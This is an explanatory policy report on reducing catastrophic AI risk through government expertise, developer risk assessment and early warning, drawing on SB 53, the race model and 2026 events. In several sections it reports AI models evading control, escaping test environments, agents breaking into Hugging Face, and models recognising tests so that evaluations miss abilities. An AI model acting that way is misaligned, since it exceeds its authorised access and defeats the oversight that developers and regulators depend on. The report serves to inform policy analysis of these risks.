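# Policy levers for reducing catastrophic AI risk: government knowledge, company risk assessment, and early warning

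## What catastrophic AI risk is and which policies are meant to reduce it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes very large harm or gives someone the means to cause it. Governments took up the subject together at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most capable AI models, with rules on transparency, safety planning and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

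Most proposals for reducing the risk are versions of three policies. A government can build its own understanding of the technology, require the companies that train the most capable models to assess the dangers, and set up monitoring that gives warning before harm occurs. All three respond to the fact that the companies know far more about their models than anyone in government does.

### What counts as catastrophic

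California put figures on the idea in September 2025, when it enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

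- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some of these limits produce odd results. Three separate attacks that cost $400 million each are outside the definition, though together they cost $1.2 billion. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a billion-dollar cyberattack also seems to be outside it, because the cyberattack clause covers only models that act without meaningful human oversight. The weapons clause has no such condition, so it covers a terrorist who supervises a model just as closely while it helps with a pathogen. The statute also excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from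 a source other than an AI model. It specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no number for its likelihood, so whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" is a matter of judgement.

Outside the statute, people more often sort the risks by how the harm comes about. In misuse, a model helps someone cause harm deliberately, for instance by helping an untrained person produce a biological weapon or by finding and exploiting weaknesses in a hospital network. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, an autonomous system with access to a power grid might make a mistake faster than its operators can catch it. In a loss of control, the system evades the people who direct it, by deceiving them or by getting out of the environment where they confined it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than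 100 experts, groups accidents and loss of control together as malfunctions. It also includes systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, which SB 53 does not cover.

### Models, developers and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Its developer is the company that trains it, not the firms that build products on top of it. Legislators need a measurable criterion, so they usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer). SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations.

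That figure is a proxy for danger, whereas *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. The definition excludes narrow systems, even harmful ones. One example is a drug-discovery program that researchers set to look for toxic molecules, which produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper suggests that more targeted rules may suit such a tool better.

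An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, to test whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer might recruit people with no laboratory training and give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. Everyone would attempt the same harmless tasks, chosen to resemble steps in handling a pathogen, and the developer would compare how far each group got. If the people with the model did much better, the model gave them help that the search engine did not.

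Real test results are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a weaker finding than proof that the models did help. They also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability.

An evaluation is one input to a risk assessment, which is a reasoned estimate of how likely and how severe a model's harms are, given its safeguards. A model that does well on the biology test may pose little risk if only forty vetted scientists can use it, but much more if anyone can download it.

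Developers publish safety frameworks, which list the risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. Frameworks typically rely on capability thresholds, meaning that the developer must strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of measured ability. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, when most work of this kind was still voluntary.

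Internal deployment, finally, is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public has access to it. Readers of SB 53 should watch the vocabulary here. In the statute "deploy" covers only making a model available to third parties, and the practice inside the company appears as "internal use". It is growing. Developers increasingly run highly capable models internally to automate AI research itself, and outsiders have little oversight of it, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

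### Why developers know more than governments

The developer of an AI system has the training data, the results of every evaluation and the staff who can interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, starts from the fact that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Companies also have limited reason to share what they know. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for UK policymakers, had already made this point and found that most information on technical progress stayed inside industry. Officials cannot easily turn to universities instead, because the cost of frontier research has moved the lead from academia to companies. Governments short of money also struggle to compete with companies for experts.

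Public release narrows the gap somewhat. Once a model is out, customers, academics and rivals experiment with it, and some publish what they find. Users discovered, for example, that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems. A model used only inside the company gets no such outside testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting information asymmetries as far deeper than those around a public release, and adds that internal systems may change faster because no customer needs a stable version. An official's review of such a system may therefore be out of date within months.

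Developers also lack some information about their own models. Anderljung and colleagues note that particular abilities can appear quite suddenly as models grow, that nobody can test for every task a general model might perform, and that later changes, such as access to new tools, can raise a model's abilities after release. This limits disclosure rules, which can give the government what a company knows but not the results of tests the company never ran.

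Publishing everything would also be unwise, because details of a model's abilities or security can help attackers and competitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for a model's capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. Officials will receive some of the information they most need only in confidence, if at all, so they need people who can understand it without the company's help.

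The gap leaves policymakers in what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting for conclusive data may expose the public to serious harm. Ziosi presents SB 53 as an attempt to ease this dilemma, mainly by producing better evidence for future legislation.

### The three levers

| Lever | Who acts | What they must do | What it produces |
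|---|---|---|---|
| Government knowledge | Public bodies, especially government AI institutes | Hire technical staff, test frontier models, follow trends in capability | A picture of the technology that does not depend on the companies |
| Company risk assessment | Developers | Evaluate their models, estimate the risks, apply safeguards, report the results | Risk assessments that outsiders can check |
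| Early warning | Developers and government together | Report incidents and measure signs of approaching danger | Notice while there is still time to act |

Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models. Governments can also rely on independent verifiers, outside organisations that check a developer's safety claims against a standard.

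In early warning, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its limits, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. An early-warning indicator is a regularly measured quantity whose changes indicate that a dangerous capability is approaching. Lead time is the interval between the warning and when the harm becomes possible. If scores on a cyberattack test suggest in March that models will be able to break into well-defended networks by September, officials have six months of lead time.

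Regulators can have very little time to act before an AI model spreads. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered it to researchers who applied for access. Within a week users had posted the model's files on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues cite this as an example of how fast AI capabilities spread. If someone had found a dangerous ability in the model after the leak, no regulator could have recalled the copies.

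This division of work took shape in two 2023 papers. Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin contributed to both, and Whittlestone and Jack Clark had already argued in 2021 that governments should monitor AI development themselves. In one of the 2023 papers, Anderljung and colleagues started from three problems: dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and capabilities spread fast. They concluded that rules covering only sensitive uses, such as policing, come too late. They proposed instead that governments support safety standards for developers, give regulators visibility into development, and secure compliance through measures ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities and warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding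 of the technology. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which is a reason to read the proposals with some care, although Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can strengthen established companies.

Janjeva and colleagues wrote their briefing a month later for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank. They covered a much wider set of harms, including job losses and election interference, and arrived at a similar division into visibility and understanding, best practices, and incentives and enforcement.

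These categories only loosely match the levers in the table. Visibility covers both a government's own knowledge and incident reporting, while standards and compliance together make up the duty on companies. Neither paper gives early warning its own heading, but each recommends parts of it, such as sharing incident reports or repeating a risk assessment when new information appears after release.

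### How the levers depend on one another

Officials who know little about AI cannot write good legal duties for AI companies. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators who don't understand the technology may aim at the wrong targets, choose remedies that don't work or cause unintended harm. For example, an official who knows only that bigger training runs produce more capable models would write a rule about the size of the training run. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from later refinement and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. SB 53 counts the computation used for later refinement towards its threshold, but not the computation used to produce answers, so a model could become more capable that way without getting closer to the threshold. Officials who lack this knowledge also depend on the companies for advice,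 which is one way an industry comes to steer its own regulator.

Governments, in turn, will learn much of what they know about frontier models from the assessments they require developers to produce. Janjeva and colleagues argue more generally that better visibility lets policymakers promote good practice with more authority and gives them a firmer basis for holding developers to account.

Officials cannot check whether a developer has met a duty without some way to monitor it. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer reports that a model in internal deployment remains below its capability threshold for cyberattacks. An official who has only the report cannot tell whether it is true, honestly mistaken, or knowingly false. The official needs to compare it with test results from a government institute or an independent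 verifier, an employee's account, or a record of incidents. Ziosi describes the Californian approach as "trust but verify," meaning that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have the power to test the claims.

A correct warning reduces risk only if someone has the authority to act on it. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), state officials and their expert advisers recommended in November 2026 that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also proposed mandatory independent testing at every stage from training to release. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Neither proposal is law. Without the power to order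 a shutdown, an official who learns that an internally deployed model has escaped its controls can only ask the company to stop it.

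## Why doing nothing relies on every developer behaving responsibly

When an official can only ask a company to stop, the outcome depends on the company. A common argument for new rules extends this point to the whole industry. It holds that a government that does nothing is betting on responsible behaviour by every developer of frontier models, year after year, in a market that rewards speed. "Doing nothing" here means adding no AI rules to the general law that already applies to any business. The argument runs as follows:

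1. One careless developer can be enough to cause a catastrophe, however careful the others are.
2. Competition penalises caution, because a developer that slows down for safety may lose ground to one that doesn't.
3. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so the company's own losses give it too little reason to prevent it.
4. Without rules, therefore, the public's safety depends on the conduct of all developers at once.

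The first premise is most convincing for misuse. If nine companies' models refuse to help with a pathogen and a tenth helps, a terrorist will use the tenth. The premise is weaker where careful developers can protect people from careless ones, for instance by using a strong model to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

The third premise depends on the size of the disaster. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It could pay for a disaster that just met California's $1 billion threshold, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a pandemic cost several trillion dollars, other people would bear nearly all the loss.

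### How a race makes caution costly

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the second premise, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

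A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε:

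- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
- If it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Unless µ is at least en, in which case they choose complete safety, they stop at s = µ/(en) and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, that probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

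Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level depends on the size of its lead. The table applies their formulas to three settings. A larger µ means that skill counts for more and cutting precautions helps a team less.

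| Setting | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but the last two rows are an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1% with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

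The same rows suggest that disclosure rules could increase risk. With five teams, the risk rises from 1% to 22% when the teams learn one another's capabilities, because close rivals then know that they are close. Requiring developers to report their capabilities confidentially to a regulator avoids this effect, but requiring them to publish might not. Developers already advertise their test scores, however, so rivals may learn little from a publication requirement.

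The teams in this model get a payoff of 0 if disaster strikes, so they bear its full harm, yet they still cut precautions. The second premise therefore doesn't depend on the third. If a company also expects outsiders to bear most of the harm, it has even less reason to be careful.

The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. It assumes that there is a single race with a single winner, that only the winner's AI can do harm, and that precautions only slow a team down. Real developers release one AI system after another, some customers pay for reliability, and the company in fourth place can cause a disaster too. But the incentive in the model carries over to real developers, so a team that would prefer everyone to be careful may still have a reason to cut its own precautions.

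The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose a law requires every team to keep its precautions, s, at 0.9 or above, and every team obeys. The risk can then be no higher than 10%. If all the teams settle at the minimum, the most capable one still wins, as it would if they had all cut their precautions equally. This explains how a company can refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely ask for a law that slows everyone.

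### An illustrative sum

Even if each developer is quite reliable, the chance that all of them behave responsibly is much lower. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but suppose for illustration that ten developers each act responsibly in a given year with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The probability that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If each developer's probability is 0.98, the result is about 0.82. Over five years, these figures fall to about 0.08 and 0.36.

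The sum leaves out three things, and each of them changes what an official should conclude from it.

Developers' conduct is correlated because they hire from the same pool of people, copy one another's practices and feel the same commercial pressure. If all ten behaved well or badly together, the probability that all were responsible would be 0.95, instead of 0.60 if they acted independently. Suppose, more realistically, that four years in five are calm, with each developer responsible with probability 0.99, and that one year in five brings an intense race in which that probability drops to 0.79. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all ten behave well is now 0.74. In the race years alone it is 0.09, with two developers careless on average. Correlation therefore makes it less common for any developer to be careless in a given year, but more likely that several are careless at once,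 which matters to a regulator whose staff can deal with one emergency at a time.

Carelessness also seldom ends in catastrophe, because most skipped tests would have found nothing. If one careless developer-year in 200 led to a catastrophe, ten developers would produce a yearly risk of about 0.10% if each had a 0.98 chance of behaving responsibly, and about 0.25% if each had a 0.95 chance. That increase of 0.15 percentage points is far smaller than the drop in the chance that all ten behave responsibly, which falls from 0.82 to 0.60. A 40% chance that at least one developer is careless is therefore not a 40% chance of disaster. This calculation also leaves out the unexpected abilities that can make even a responsible developer's model dangerous.

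Finally, rules do not guarantee that every developer will behave responsibly, because companies break them, misread them or comply on paper only. Even so, a law that raised each developer's probability of behaving responsibly in a given year from 0.95 to 0.98 would be a considerable success. It would cut the chance that at least one of the ten was careless that year from about 40% to 18%.

### The record of voluntary restraint

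Doing nothing is a bet on how developers will behave when nobody compels them. Anthropic made the best-known promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic removed that unconditional pledge in February 2026.

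Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the second premise, stated by a company that is itself competing. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the pledge in anticipation of a conflict with competitors. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

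In the company's defence, an employee's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Anthropic therefore technically followed its own terms. But a pledge that a company may withdraw if its competitors continue gives the public little protection when they do. Under the new version, Anthropic grades itself against public goals, reports regularly on risk, and makes stricter commitments that apply only when it is confident that other developers are doing the same.

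A developer can also stop giving governments access for voluntary testing. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute access before the launch, although it had given access to similar US organisations. This was the first time the institute had missed testing an Anthropic model before release. Nobody has confirmed the reason. The US had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models in June, and UK officials suspected a wider protectionist shift, so the case is weak evidence that Anthropic was careless. It does suggest that the institute's access depended on the company's consent. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra,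 its flagship model, at about the same time.

Older promises have a mixed record. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on security testing, information sharing and the labelling of AI-generated content. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their commitments under a new president, and only some said they would. An earlier review by MIT Technology Review, cited by FedScoop, found progress on adversarial testing and watermarking but less on public reporting of what the models could do, which is what a regulator would most want. The companies might also have done some of this work without a pledge.

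The evidence for voluntary restraint comes mostly from the second half of 2026. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). No law required either step. Shelving a finished product is expensive, so the decision suggests that companies sometimes put safety before revenue. The training pause is less reassuring because it came only after the attack, which an earlier pause might have prevented.

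Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment (how far a model acts as its developer intends). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI reports that he called the delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also began testing a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

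*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the hostile newsletter Tech Trenches, raises good objections to treating this as proof. Outsiders never saw the original training schedule, so they cannot check that a delay took place, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The company also released new models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. Tech Trenches concedes that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This helps the case for rules, because the most believable evidence of the pause comes from a disclosure backed by legal penalties.

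Rivals did not obviously follow. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account critical of Anthropic. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Amodei doesn't think restraint by individual companies is enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure wide compliance.

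### The White House Accord

The most ambitious voluntary arrangement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

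The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things;
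- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

This outline is sensible and resembles what a legal duty might contain. But the Accord is neither a statute nor an executive order, and it names no agency to check compliance and no penalty for failure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both claim compliance after very different checks.

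In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment examines the Accord's wording. By law, the committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. The Accord's key sentence instead reads "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should", the former official argues, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. A firmer line, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has no date or consequence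 attached.

At a later meeting, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. The deadlines make the Accord easier to judge, because outsiders can ask in January whether each company has an auditor and who it is, but they don't make it enforceable. A company that misses one faces embarrassment, and possibly the administration's displeasure, but no fine. A company that falsely claimed to have met one might be liable under general laws against deceptive business practices.

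### Objections and replies

An important objection is that those general laws, including liability law, already apply to AI developers, so a government that passes no AI statute has not left them free to do as they like. On 16 November 2026, for example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It is suing under two existing laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It wants court orders, the surrender of profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major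 AI laboratory has identified, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

The objection is correct, and advocates of new rules should stop calling the alternative a legal vacuum, but liability has limits as a protection against catastrophe. It usually takes effect after the harm is done. California sued four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. The penalties may also be small. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents in testing. If a court counted each of these as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, though it could count differently and the other remedies could cost far more. Above all, a claimant needs evidence that the company holds. Bonta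 says OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the true extent of the violations unknown. A duty to report would make such a suit easier to bring, so liability and regulation work best together. Amodei proposes to keep both. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on his essay, says he would hold companies liable for harm caused by a lack of due care even if they had complied with AI regulations.

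Another worry is that early rules may lock in mistakes, and the history of Anthropic's own policy supports it. The company issued the first version in September 2023, revised it three times by May 2025, rewrote it in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In the February rewrite, the company stopped using fixed safety levels as the framework for its industry-wide recommendations. It also said it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. If a legislature had copied the 2023 scheme into law, it would have been enforcing a design that Anthropic had since replaced.

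This is a strong case against writing specific tests or safeguards into a statute, but a much weaker one against duties to disclose, report incidents or give reasons for a claim of safety, since those duties can stay the same while the tests change. Legislators can also attach expiry dates or require periodic reviews. The other half of the evidence dilemma is that waiting has risks too.

Critics also say that rules protect incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised this objection to Amodei's proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules designed for laboratories that can afford many lawyers let established companies write the rules and keep competitors out. He also said that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down. There are grounds for suspicion, since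 Amodei published his proposals eleven days after his company listed its shares, and a compliance department costs a large company proportionately less than a small one.

But Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, as Mynavi News reports, so they wouldn't cover a small firm that builds products on someone else's model. A challenger would face the rules as it approached the frontier, when it would already be spending heavily on computing power. A safety report might be a minor expense by then, but a licence that took a year to obtain could ruin the company. The objection is therefore much stronger against licensing than against reporting. Le Pogam's point about officials should be answered separately, with written criteria for using a shutdown power and a right of appeal to a court.

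Domestic laws don't bind foreign developers, and Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. In the illustrative calculation, suppose a law raises the probability that a developer is responsible from 0.95 to 0.98 for eight of the ten developers, but leaves it at 0.95 for two foreign ones. The probability that all ten are responsible is then 0.77, compared with 0.60 with no law and 0.82 with a law that covers everyone. On these figures, a partial law achieves most of the benefit. But this assumes that the foreign developers don't become more reckless as they catch up, and the race model gives a reason to fear that they would.

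The more time a rule takes, the more it shortens the lead. A safety report that staff write alongside development takes almost no extra time. Amodei also wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. A developer that produced three such models a year would spend 180 to 270 days waiting, which is close to the whole lead. That is an upper bound, since other work would continue during the wait. Even so, the objection to compulsory delays is serious, though it is very weak when applied to duties to test and report.

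The last objection is that the danger is overstated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity. They expect it to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt a new method even after it works in a laboratory. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. They doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much to prevent misuse and would put more effort into defences elsewhere, such as better computer security. If they are right, the first premise is much weaker, since a careless developer could rarely cause a catastrophe on its own.

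The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and Bonta dismisses talk of rogue machines. He calls the attack the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a normal management failure like this. But the agents escaped from a developer's own test environment before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection. The disagreement about catastrophe matters less for policy than it appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor favour gathering better evidence about how AI is used and how it fails, which overlaps with much of what advocates of new rules want. The two sides disagree about restrictions on who may develop or release a model.

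### Whether rules would improve the odds

If all four steps of the argument are right, they show that doing nothing relies on every developer behaving responsibly, but not that any particular rule would help. Supporters of a rule must also show that it would change the behaviour of developers who would otherwise be careless, and that the reduction in risk outweighs the rule's drawbacks. A reporting requirement could fail the first test if nobody checks the reports. Careful companies would spend staff time on honest reports and careless ones would submit reassuring ones, but no developer would become more likely to act responsibly.

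The illustrative figures also give a rough idea of when a rule would be worth its cost. Moving ten developers from 0.95 to 0.98 cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. At a cost to the industry of $100 million a year, the rule would pay for itself only if the average catastrophe did more than about $67 billion in damage. If carelessness led to catastrophe ten times less often than assumed, the break-even point would be about $670 billion. People who expect the worst AI disasters to resemble a severe pandemic will think the damage would easily exceed both figures, while those who expect something closer to a large data breach will think it would fall short. Much of the dispute about regulation is over these inputs, and an official who writes them down can see which one most affects the conclusion.

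Experts have been doubtful about most of the options. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report a study for RAND, a US research organisation, in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts considered whether each category was desirable and feasible as a way to give developers reasons to lower the probability of a catastrophe. They answered the same questions in three online rounds and could revise their judgements after learning what the group thought, a process known as the Delphi method.

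The panel rated most categories as uncertain on both counts and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. It rated two categories as most promising, incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may depend on the states and on voluntary action, and they recommend well-structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

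These ratings are a serious problem for the argument that audits should be mandatory because inaction is a bet. But they come from a panel of only 24 people, all in the United States. A low overall rating for a mandatory measure may also mean that panelists thought Congress would never pass it, not that they thought it wouldn't work.

RAND published the study in March 2026 but questioned the panel in January and February 2025. That was seven months before California enacted SB 53, a year before Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause, and about a year and a half before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's withdrawal was a setback for the voluntary approach that the panel had ranked near the top. The same experts might rate mandatory audits higher today, or they might cite the pauses of 2026 as support for their original view. Until someone repeats the study, it is best read as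 a record of expert opinion before most of the relevant evidence existed.

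## Giving government its own knowledge of AI capabilities

Expert opinion on AI goes out of date quickly, and so do the briefings that ministers get. A briefing usually passes on what a developer has found about its own models. A government that wants to find out for itself has to do six things:

1. name a body responsible for knowing what frontier models can do;
2. hire people who can test them;
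3. get access to models before release;
4. run its own tests;
5. turn the results into advice that a minister can use;
6. rehearse the decisions in exercises.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined 24 countries and found that most had better prepared institutions than technical evaluation or verification. They used only public information, so they may have missed secret testing.

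### The 2021 proposal

The idea that governments should measure AI continuously, as they measure inflation or road traffic, comes from *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). At the time, governments learned about AI mainly by convening experts when a problem came up. Whittlestone and Clark thought this was too slow, and pointed to facial recognition, which private firms had deployed widely before officials were ready for it. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes.

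For systems already in use, they wanted governments to measure bias, robustness (whether a system still works in unfamiliar conditions) and potential for harmful use. For new capabilities, they suggested tracking benchmark scores, the research fields that attract most attention, and the data, computing power and money that go into them. Such inputs can sometimes give earlier warning than performance does. If research on AI hacking rose sharply, for example, a government could put more money into computer defence.

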